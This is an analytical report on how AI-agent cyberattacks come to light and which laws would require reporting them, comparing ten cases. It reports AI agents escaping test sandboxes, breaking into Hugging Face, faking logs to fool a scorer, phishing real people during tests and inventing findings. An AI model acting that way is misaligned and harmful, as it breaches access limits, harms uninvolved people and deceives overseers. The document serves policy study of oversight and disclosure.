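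*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted models once open-weight ones offer similar value. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Its result against Mythos 5 doesn't show which model is better, because 3 successes in 10 and 2 in 10 are too close. Two newer OpenAI models have also completed a harder network that both models failed to complete. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is available to anyone, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. For many attacks, attackers probably no longer have an incentive to stay on a provider's servers.

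### Why a test cannot show who uses a model

These tests had the same limits as AISI's earlier tests of Mythos Preview, and the designers of the 32-step network had built in a route to the end. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it a way in.

CAISI also learns nothing about users from these tests. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it saw only its own requests. CAISI warns that results may differ on the developers' own services, especially for safeguards. Its evaluations therefore do not show whether DeepSeek's service would have refused or flagged knaithe's requests.

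An official could not use the rankings to guess which models hackers prefer, either. DeepSeek's models have appeared in the knaithe case, the FortiGate campaign and the South Korean bank attacks, although Zhipu and Moonshot have released stronger ones. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was already available when hackers attacked the banks. Hackers may choose a model because it is cheap, familiar or already built into their tools. Investigators may also recognise DeepSeek's models more often than others.

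Purchasing records are also weak evidence of actual attacks. In a notice for a cyber range (a training network) published on 10 July 2026, the Chinese military named DeepSeek and asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is good evidence of intent, but armies also practise attacks to defend against them, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek.

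### Western states' own programmes

Most of the published cases come from American, Israeli and European companies, such as Google, Dream and Bitdefender. These companies mainly protect Western organisations and their allies, so they mostly find attackers who target those customers. A company that found an American operation might well not publish it, since Western governments are among the industry's customers. A list of known attackers will therefore contain many Chinese and Russian names and few, if any, Western ones, regardless of what Western states are doing.

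Chinese authorities accuse the United States of hacking. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. Outsiders could not check the evidence, which is also true of many Western accusations against China.

Contracts give a better idea of American plans. Red Hot Cyber's *Multi-threaded Hacking* (2025) reports that Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, had a contract worth up to $12.6 million with US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations. Twenty also had a research contract, which Griffin (2026) attributes to the Navy. Griffin describes Twenty's product as agents that automate attacks on hundreds of targets at once.

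When the startup Twenty (2025) came out of secrecy, it said in a press release that it was working with the US military and intelligence agencies on "intelligent, agentic, end-to-end systems" for every stage of an offensive operation. The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn* reports that its investors include In-Q-Tel, a fund with links to the CIA, and that its staff include veterans of Cyber Command and the NSA. In June 2026, the company raised another $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026). Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, declined to give details of its government contracts.

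Nobody outside the government can tell from this whether Twenty's agents have ever attacked a real target. The government may spend less than the full amount of a contract worth "up to" $12.6 million, and start-ups that are raising money have reason to overstate what their products can do. The contracts do show that Cyber Command was willing to pay for such a system.

The command's interest in automation predates Twenty. Griffin describes a Pentagon project called IKE, whose contract had grown to $190 million by 2024. Its AI could reportedly go ahead with an attack if the chance of success was high enough. That would be a striking degree of autonomy, but Griffin presents the claim only as reported, and IKE may have worked very differently from today's agents.

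The fullest official account comes from Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He is responsible for bringing AI into both attack and defence. He said 2026 was the first year the command had dedicated funding for AI programmes, and he spoke of what the command would know "if we train a model to go hack an entire country". He said existing military rules on hospitals, schools and other civilian sites would apply.

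Novotny ruled out full autonomy. "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," he said, though the command is testing different levels of human oversight. His promise would allow a person to approve every break-in, as GTG-1002's operators did, or to approve a list of several hundred targets once and let the agents work. The Army's part of the command seems to be moving more slowly, at least on paper. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes a plan that leads to "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". But *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a 2026 research agenda by other government researchers, says agents already carry out complex offensive and defensive tasks.

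Novotny also said the command was building systems that could switch between models, in case its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model". If an American team self-hosted Qwen for an operation, no AI company would have logs of it, and a victim who identified the model might suspect China. A model's country of origin is therefore poor evidence of who used it, just as the attack tool's origin was in the FortiGate campaign.

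Allied governments have disclosed even less. Britain acknowledged in 2023 that its National Cyber Force carries out operations every day, but it does not describe individual operations. Twenty says in a press release that its products are for "U.S. and allied" operations, but it does not name an ally. Neither statement shows that an allied state has used AI agents in an attack.

### What secret intelligence may add

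All of this concerns what the public can see, but intelligence agencies may see far more. An agency that gets into a hacker's computer can read the AI agent's instructions and logs, even if the model is self-hosted. It could also get into a Chinese AI company's servers and read records the company would never hand over.

Western agencies have broken into both technology companies and state hacking groups before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had spent a long time inside the network of a Russian state hacking group and had watched its members through a security camera. If an agency has similar access to a Chinese hacking group today, it may know which models the group uses and how much those models do without human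 help.

The House report offers a hint of such knowledge. The committees received classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex. Somebody also identified people associated with a military bureau among those entering Zhipu's headquarters. That information may have come from an intelligence agency or from commercial data, such as mobile phone locations. Egan and Nie are judging from outside when they say that the US government has no systematic way to identify AI-enabled attacks, and officials with access to secret material may disagree.

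Even excellent access would leave gaps. An agency has to choose whom to spy on, and it will usually choose foreign states and major criminal groups over somebody like knaithe. Its files are therefore as selective as a company's threat reports and can't be used to count attacks reliably. A network without an internet connection, like the one the Chinese military described, is also much harder to get into than a company's servers.

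Secrecy can also keep information from officials who need it. Warning a victim may reveal how the agency learned of the attack, so it may wait or say nothing. Parts of the same government can also have different access to AI models. According to Axios, the NSA had Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while CISA, the agency that helps American organisations defend themselves, did not.

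## What companies must report to governments

Intelligence agencies can spy on attackers, but most other officials depend on what companies tell them. American lawmakers have created separate reporting duties for victims of attacks and for AI developers, but an outsider's misuse of a model in an attack can go unreported under both. A bank that reports a break-in may not know that an AI agent carried it out. The model's developer may have a full log of what the agent did, but American AI laws rarely require developers to tell anyone.

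### Victims' reports

In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). It will require many companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report a serious incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, although Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 as if it already applied. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule and sent it to the White House for review a year later. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule was still pending on 10 November 2026. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

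The text of the final rule is not public, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies will have to report anything about AI. CISA's voluntary reporting form gives some indication. On 9 November the agency introduced a more detailed version, with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders. The form uses MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to describe the attacker's actions. Mascellino mentions no question about AI, and Anthropic had concluded in June that the catalogue had no entries for a model directing an attack. CISA could therefore receive an accurate report of an AI agent's attack and classify it as an ordinary one.

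CISA could easily add a question about AI, but many victims could not answer it. The agency would probably learn more from logs and timings, which it could compare across victims. It says it wants better data to connect activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Such comparisons would help in a case like the FortiGate campaign, where each victim saw only what happened to its own firewall.

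Companies object that the CIRCIA rule would duplicate reporting they already do for other regulators. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

Voluntary sharing depends on a different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). It protects companies from liability when they share threat data with one another or with the government, but doesn't require them to report anything. Congress had extended the law until the end of September 2026. A stopgap funding measure then moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

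About three dozen business groups asked Congress in November to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for ten years, citing the threat from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held out for a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The law has lapsed several times in two years. On 8 December the House proposed another short extension, in a bill to fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to lead Paul's committee next year. She was one of the two senators who asked when the White House had learned of GTG-1002.

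Even if Congress renewed the law permanently, AI developers might still be unsure what it protects. Congress wrote it with technical traces in mind, such as a malicious file or network address. It less clearly protects a company that hands over a customer's long conversation with a model, and a cautious lawyer might advise against sharing one.

### Three state laws for AI developers

Developers' duties come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

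All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. The wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law. An incident must fit at least one of four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
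2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition excludes lawful activity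 by the federal government, such as a lawful attack by US Cyber Command.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |

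In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations there, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The information about who receives reports in Illinois comes from a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats.

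The reports can contain very little detail. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York requires the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Californian officials may pass a report to the federal government but do not have to. They must first seriously consider trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The FBI or CISA might therefore never see a report that would help them recognise an attack elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI, since the federal government is best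 placed to act on that information.

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page has a portal where members of the public can also file a report. A victim or security researcher could report an incident even if the developer did not, though few would know enough to show that it qualified.

### The Hugging Face test

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when only California's law was in force. Arnold and Llerena applied the three states' shared definition to the case and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

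The categories on model weights and loss of control do not apply because nobody died or was injured. The damage was also too small for the category on catastrophic harm. The case otherwise fits that category closely, because the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. The law therefore requires companies to report this kind of behaviour only after a disaster.

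Deception is the only category that is debatable. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, because they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might also have been using every available means to solve the task. The evidence for deception strengthened in August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their logs, although they were apparently trying to fool the scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff.

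The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so this exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

The hardest condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena see a large gap between this break-in, with its limited costs, and an event that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. But hundreds of agents working together to attack a company with zero-days may be what one would expect to see before something much worse. The law does not specify how much the risk has to increase.

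The state took the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He said this 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

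KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the incident, but it doesn't report which ones or when. California could also have learned something through a separate requirement that large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether any of OpenAI's mentioned the agents' behaviour in May and June.

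The same gap has appeared since. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover incidents in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. It also did not cover a May incident in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

### GTG-1002 under the same test

Anthropic had no duty to report the GTG-1002 espionage campaign under SB 53, because California's governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Anthropic noticed the campaign. If SB 53 had been in force then, the campaign would have failed the law's reporting test more clearly than the Hugging Face break-in did.

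Nobody stole Claude's weights, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. The operators deceived Claude, but the law has no category for that. Claude's invented findings misled the operators, not Anthropic, and Claude did not use deception to escape Anthropic's monitoring.

The category on catastrophic harm does not clearly cover the attack, for two reasons. First, there is no public estimate of the damage to compare with the billion-dollar threshold, though stolen trade secrets could count towards it because the law's definition of property includes intangible things. Second, people supervised the attack, approving the move to a live attack and the use of stolen logins. A court might have to decide whether typing "Yes, continue" is "meaningful" oversight. If it is, an attacker who approves each break-in makes the attack less likely to be reportable, even though the victims are no better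 off.

Misuse by outsiders can go unreported because the state laws mainly address accidents and the worst disasters. GTG-1002 was deliberate and partly supervised, and its cost is unknown. Once the CIRCIA rule is in force, a victim in a critical industry might have to report such an attack, but could probably describe only the intrusion. China's rules for public AI services, by contrast, require a company that discovers a customer's illegal activity to report it.

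### Europe's broader definition

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering misuse. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a harm such as death, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

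The word "indirectly" can cover harm done by a person who misuses the model. The Act sets no threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. Developers can sign a 2025 code of practice to help show that they comply. The code gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, or two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted. They must also describe the chain of events and the model's part in it, which is much more detail than California's short statement requires.

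The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. GTG-1002 might count too, but the Act's list of harms does not mention espionage, so Anthropic or a regulator would have to argue that the theft had seriously harmed property or breached data protection rights. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the duty in the Act still applies to developers that do not sign.

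Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, organisations in important sectors that suffer a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The directive does not require them to say whether AI was involved, so Europe also relies on the developer for that information.

American officials could benefit from these reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They recommend that the United States use this route, since the AI Office may otherwise know more than the US government about incidents involving some American models.

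### A review board with subpoena power

Egan and Nie propose an AI Security Review Board to investigate AI's role in serious incidents, starting with cyberattacks. Their model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 with members from federal agencies and private companies. Its best-known investigation examined how Chinese state hackers broke into American officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. The board blamed "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft said it was adopting all 16 recommendations addressed to it.

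The Trump administration dissolved the board in early 2025. Egan and Nie admit that it had few resources, part-time members and no power to demand documents. The board they propose would have a budget, full-time experts and subpoena power, and it would publish its findings. They argue that it would still be needed alongside CIRCIA, because a report filed within 72 hours cannot explain how an attack worked.

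Such a board could have addressed many of the open questions about GTG-1002. It could have used Anthropic's logs to check how often people intervened, then published its conclusion without releasing the prompts. It might also have compared the logs with the victims' evidence, which no outsider has done publicly.

California's experience suggests that subpoena power would not be enough. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that the state's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. He says he received little that was not already public. A board would also need staff who knew which records to demand, and courts willing to enforce its orders quickly.

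The board would also need to learn of an attack before it could investigate. Egan and Nie want the government to build better channels for sharing information alongside the board. Without those channels, the board would mostly examine cases that companies had already chosen to publish.

### A shared exchange for warning signs

An exchange could reveal attacks earlier, because combining several AI providers' records might expose an operation that an attacker had split among them. The providers could contribute network addresses, account details and request patterns, and the government could add victims' reports.

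*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar design for reporting dangerous model abilities. Developers and researchers who discover such an ability would report it to a government coordinator, which would pass the important reports to agencies that can respond. The idea comes from the way security researchers privately warn software makers about flaws. The scheme would have to be adapted to cover attacks under way.

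The main practical danger is too many reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies unsure of their duties may report everything to avoid liability, as has happened with the American hotline for images of child abuse. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in a year, and many security professionals make requests that look suspicious. A duty to report every suspicious request would make the serious cases hard to find. Governments could instead require a report only when a developer confirms that somebody has used its model to enter a system without permission. That rule would have covered GTG-1002 without requiring a report on everyone who asked Claude to write malware.

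Someone would also have to run the exchange. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that running it is traditionally the government's role and that AI companies should not take it over. Companies have an incentive to limit their own liability, while the government has to consider everyone's security. But Ji and Lohn note that the government has cut resources at CISA, the obvious agency for the job.

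### Wider triggers and the objections to them

Arnold and Llerena would redefine a reportable incident as one likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, for instance because it was unexpected, revealed an advanced hacking ability or exposed a failure of safeguards. A loss of control would be enough by itself, even if nobody was hurt.

Under a trigger like that, OpenAI's duty to report might have begun on 5 July, when its staff knew that agents had taken over an internal service. Illinois's and New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, around the time the agents got back online. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. An earlier report might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI resumed testing after the takeover.

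Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask how a company detected an incident and whether it had seen similar ones before. If a regulator had asked OpenAI the second question in July, a truthful answer would have revealed the warnings from May and June, which OpenAI published only in August. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to revise the rules as knowledge improves. New York has given its new office rulemaking authority. California requires its Department of Technology to suggest annual updates only to the law's definitions of frontier models and covered developers, not to its definition of a critical safety incident.

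In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it in 2024. His claim is plausible because SB 1047 covered models that acted autonomously without a user's request. But it applied only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and people could have disputed whether this attack did.

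In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also say that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They defend the law's general approach as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. A duty to report incidents will produce little of that evidence if it hardly ever applies.

Wider reporting duties would take up staff time during an emergency, when the same people may be trying to stop the attack. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the incident is over. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports. This seems reasonable for large developers, which already write long accounts of incidents they choose to disclose.

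Liability is a more difficult objection. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and other developers may conclude that admitting such failures invites legal action. Legal protection for the act of reporting would reduce that fear, as CISA 2015 does for sharing threat data. Lawmakers could protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes, but a company may still worry that prosecutors will use the report to guide an investigation.

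A duty to report worrying test results could also give companies a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies submit some findings in anonymous, combined form. Illinois law also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might find an incident that the company had decided not to report.

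Confidential reports would protect trade secrets and keep attackers from learning how companies detect them, but the public would have to rely on officials' judgement. A review board that published its findings would partly remedy this, because people could see how the government had interpreted the most serious cases.

The federal government could replace the patchwork of state rules, but Mission Local notes that the country still has no comprehensive federal AI law. The closest federal precedent was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's reporting duty, and New York's does too, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new federal duty could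 therefore take over without much conflict, but it would leave the same attacks unreported if it had the same narrow definition.

### What would reach self-hosted models

Most of these proposals require the developer to see what its model is doing, so a wider trigger would add little when an attacker self-hosts an open-weight model. The developer could still report dangerous abilities before releasing a model, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. That would warn the government about what attackers might soon be able to do, but it would not identify the attackers. Some open-weight models may also fall below California's computing threshold, and enforcing a state law against a developer in China would be difficult.

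An exchange would help only if victims and security firms also contributed to it. They could share attack tools, traces from victims' systems and the contents of exposed workspaces, none of which requires a developer's logs. A review board could also subpoena an American victim or a company that had unknowingly rented machines to the attacker, but it could not demand records from a computer in a hacker's home in Zhuhai.

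Cloud companies could make some self-hosted attacks easier to trace. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that firms renting out computing power could keep records and help verify compliance. Such a firm might know who paid for the machines an agent ran on, even if it could not read the agent's instructions. Attackers could respond by using stolen accounts, foreign providers or their own hardware.

A victim's duty to report does not depend on where the model ran or who trained it. CIRCIA is therefore the American law most likely to alert the government to attacks by self-hosted agents, if victims notice the break-ins and CISA collects the evidence needed to recognise an agent.

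## The cases compared

As far as the public record shows, none of the best-documented attacks by AI agents became public because a law required someone to report it. The table compares ten of these attacks. It includes only those in which agents did much of the hands-on work, which excludes cases such as the FortiGate campaign, where a person still ran the intrusions. The last column shows the number of days from the first known activity to the first public account.

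| Case and date | Presumed operator | Model and framework | What people did | Confirmed result | Discovery | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Chinese state group, high confidence | Claude Code, custom framework | Chose targets, approved key steps | Entered "a handful" of about 30 targets | Anthropic, provider logs | About 59, from detection |
| GTG-50014, before September 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Set broad goals, demanded ransoms | In one theft, took 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies | Anthropic, provider logs | Unknown |
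| GTG-50020, before September 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | Claude | Set the scope for each target | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim and model keys from another | Anthropic, provider logs | Unknown |
| GTG-50029, before September 2026 | One French-speaking activist | Claude, with sub-agents | Chose targets, directed agents | Entered at least 14 of 42 targets | Anthropic, provider logs | Unknown |
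| Six-hour credential theft, April–June 2026 | Unnamed, suspected financial motive | Unnamed coding chatbot, improvised framework | Prepared the instructions | Took thousands of credentials | Mandiant, incident response | 70–160 |
| knaithe's agent, May 2026 | An individual in Zhuhai, moderate confidence | DeepSeek, Hermes | Gave at least one order | No break-ins | Unit 42, exposed workspace | 84 |
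| Thai finance ministry, June–July 2026 | Chinese speaker, low-to-medium confidence | Unnamed model, Hermes | Gave some instructions, switched off approvals | Compromised several systems, no known data theft | Hunt.io and Diachenko, exposed workspace | About 26 |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | User of simplified Chinese, no group named | Unnamed model, Hermes and OpenClaw | Chose the target, sent some messages | Entered 85 accounts, took 2,564 records | Dream, exposed workspace | 42 |
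| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, by its own account | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Set up a test, ordered no attack on Hugging Face | Reached internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face, own monitoring | 8 |
| exploit_agent, published November 2026 | Russian speaker, unnamed | Several models, custom framework | Built the system, supplied access keys | Some break-ins, number undisclosed | Google, exposed workspace | Unknown |

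### Who deploys the agents

Only two of the ten cases have an operator named with high confidence, both times by the company whose model carried out the attack. Anthropic blamed the Chinese state for GTG-1002, and OpenAI identified itself as the operator in the other case. Hugging Face's own investigation supports OpenAI's account, while no outsider has publicly confirmed Anthropic's. In the knaithe case, Unit 42 identified a city and an online alias with moderate confidence. In most of the other cases, investigators have identified only a language or a likely motive.

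Three of the cases appear to involve criminals, and two appear to involve individuals acting alone. The attack on Taiwan might be a state operation, like GTG-1002. Tenable weighed three explanations for it: a state agency, a contractor or patriotic hacker close to the state, and an impostor. It judged the contractor or patriotic hacker most likely and a state agency almost as likely. But Tenable notes that only Dream has published an analysis of the files, so Tenable's ranking relies on Dream's evidence alone. The operators of exploit_agent and of the agent in Thailand's finance ministry could fit any of these categories.

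OpenAI is the only AI developer in the table, but other developers' models have attacked outsiders too. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) traces Google's incidents to the same defects in test environments that had caused trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In Meta's case, the security company Irregular was running the test, so the developer and the operator were different companies.

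A government body, Britain's AI Security Institute, has also been the operator. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, summarises the incident. Between 25 and 28 July, agents that the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 19 instances. The agents, mainly Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, created fake GitHub accounts and aimed phishing messages at real people unconnected with the tests. The institute reported no real-world harm.

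### Success rates and their denominators

A success rate needs a count of attempts as well as successes, and few of these cases have both. If Anthropic's "handful" of successful intrusions means three to five out of roughly 30 targets, the rate was between 10% and 17%. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the intrusions it could validate. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, or 33%. On the exposed server that VULONE examined in October, 48 of 66 operations, or 73%, gained some access.

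These percentages measure different things. Anthropic's percentage and the one from the activist's case are based on targets, while VULONE's is based on operations, and an operator may run several operations against one target. "Some level of access" is also an easier standard to meet than an intrusion Anthropic could confirm.

In the recovered session, knaithe's agent had no successes, but the number of attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. The total could be one session, four systems running vulnerable software, or about 90 n8n addresses. Four failures would prove little even if they were independent, since an attack that works half the time has a one in 16 chance of failing four times in a row. These four were not independent, because each system lacked a setting that the attack required.

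For Taiwan there is a total of what the agents took but no full count of their failures. According to Tenable, the agents generated likely passwords from employees' identifiers and got into 85 accounts. If they had tried 100 accounts, their success rate would be 85%, but if they had tried 10,000, it would be below 1%. In the one failure Tenable describes, the agents reviewed sample code for the government's login system, but none of the flaws they reported gave them a confirmed way in. The six-hour credential theft also lacks a full count of failures, so the "thousands" of stolen credentials could have come from a few careless organisations or a very large number of attempts.

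The Hugging Face break-in has unusually detailed records, which make the choice of denominator look even more arbitrary. Miggo, a security company, writes that investigators reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, of which 2,911 directly executed commands. The agents broke into the company they attacked, so they succeeded against one target out of one, or once in roughly 17,600 actions. Miggo argues that people would discard weak ideas before testing them because their time is valuable, whereas an agent tries the next variant. A low success rate per action therefore doesn't mean an agent is ineffective.

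Averaging the cases would hide these differences. GTG-1002, the activist and VULONE's operator together succeeded 66 times in 138, or 48%, if GTG-1002 had four successes. The average of their three percentages is 40%. Including the 90 addresses that knaithe's agent probed lowers the combined rate to 29%. None of these numbers is an estimate of how likely the next agent attack is to succeed, because the targets were not equally well defended and companies prefer to publish notable cases, which tend to be the successful ones.

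### How the attacks came to light

The ten cases divide by the route that led to the first public account.

| Route | Cases | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | 4 | A developer that looks for misuse and publishes what it finds |
| Exposed workspace | 4 | An attacker's mistake, and a researcher who finds the files |
| Victim's own monitoring | 1 | A victim that notices the attack and says so |
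| Incident response | 1 | A victim that calls in investigators and allows them to publish |

The public therefore learned of eight of the ten through a developer's cooperation or an attacker's carelessness. Anthropic reported all four cases that came from provider logs. That may reflect its willingness to publish, or attackers' preference for Claude, as much as the amount of hacking on its service. OpenAI's records also helped in the Hugging Face case, but only to identify the operator, since the victim had already detected the break-in.

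Providers can detect an operation from their logs before there is a victim whose monitoring could catch it. SiliconANGLE describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design a framework for automating the early stages of an intrusion. Google disabled the group's assets while the group was still trying to build the framework.

The same article shows how attackers can avoid this kind of detection. Google suspects another group linked to China, UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it has broken into. The model and perhaps its instructions are then on machines the victim rents, where incident responders can look for them, so this method may leave more evidence than running the model on the attackers' own machines.

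The public record does not show that a government saw any of the ten attacks first. Taiwan is the best candidate because its alerts went out more than three weeks before Dream published, but the date Dream found the files is not public. In the Thai and GTG-1002 cases, a company told officials about the attack before the public learned of it.

Two cases differ from those in the table. Britain's institute could report its agents' 19 unauthorised actions within days because it ran the tests itself. Switzerland's agency announced five agent attacks after affected companies came forward, but it has published too little about them for a comparison with the other cases.

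The fastest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced the break-in about eight days after the agents got back online. The public learned five days later that the agents were OpenAI's. In the other cases with known dates, disclosure took between 26 and 160 days.

### Rival claims to be first

Anthropic (November 2025), Dream (August 2026) and Google (November 2026) each announced something unprecedented. Their claims can all be true because each company defined its "first" differently.

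Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". People still made four to six decisions in each hacking campaign. Anthropic also claimed it was the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection, including government agencies.

Dream therefore could not call the Taiwan campaign the first agent attack on a government. According to Tenable, Dream's Amir Becker called the level of autonomy unprecedented against a government target. That claim about degree depends on how often the operator stepped in, which Dream has not published. Tenable also quotes Trey Ford, who called the campaign "the first one we've heard about".

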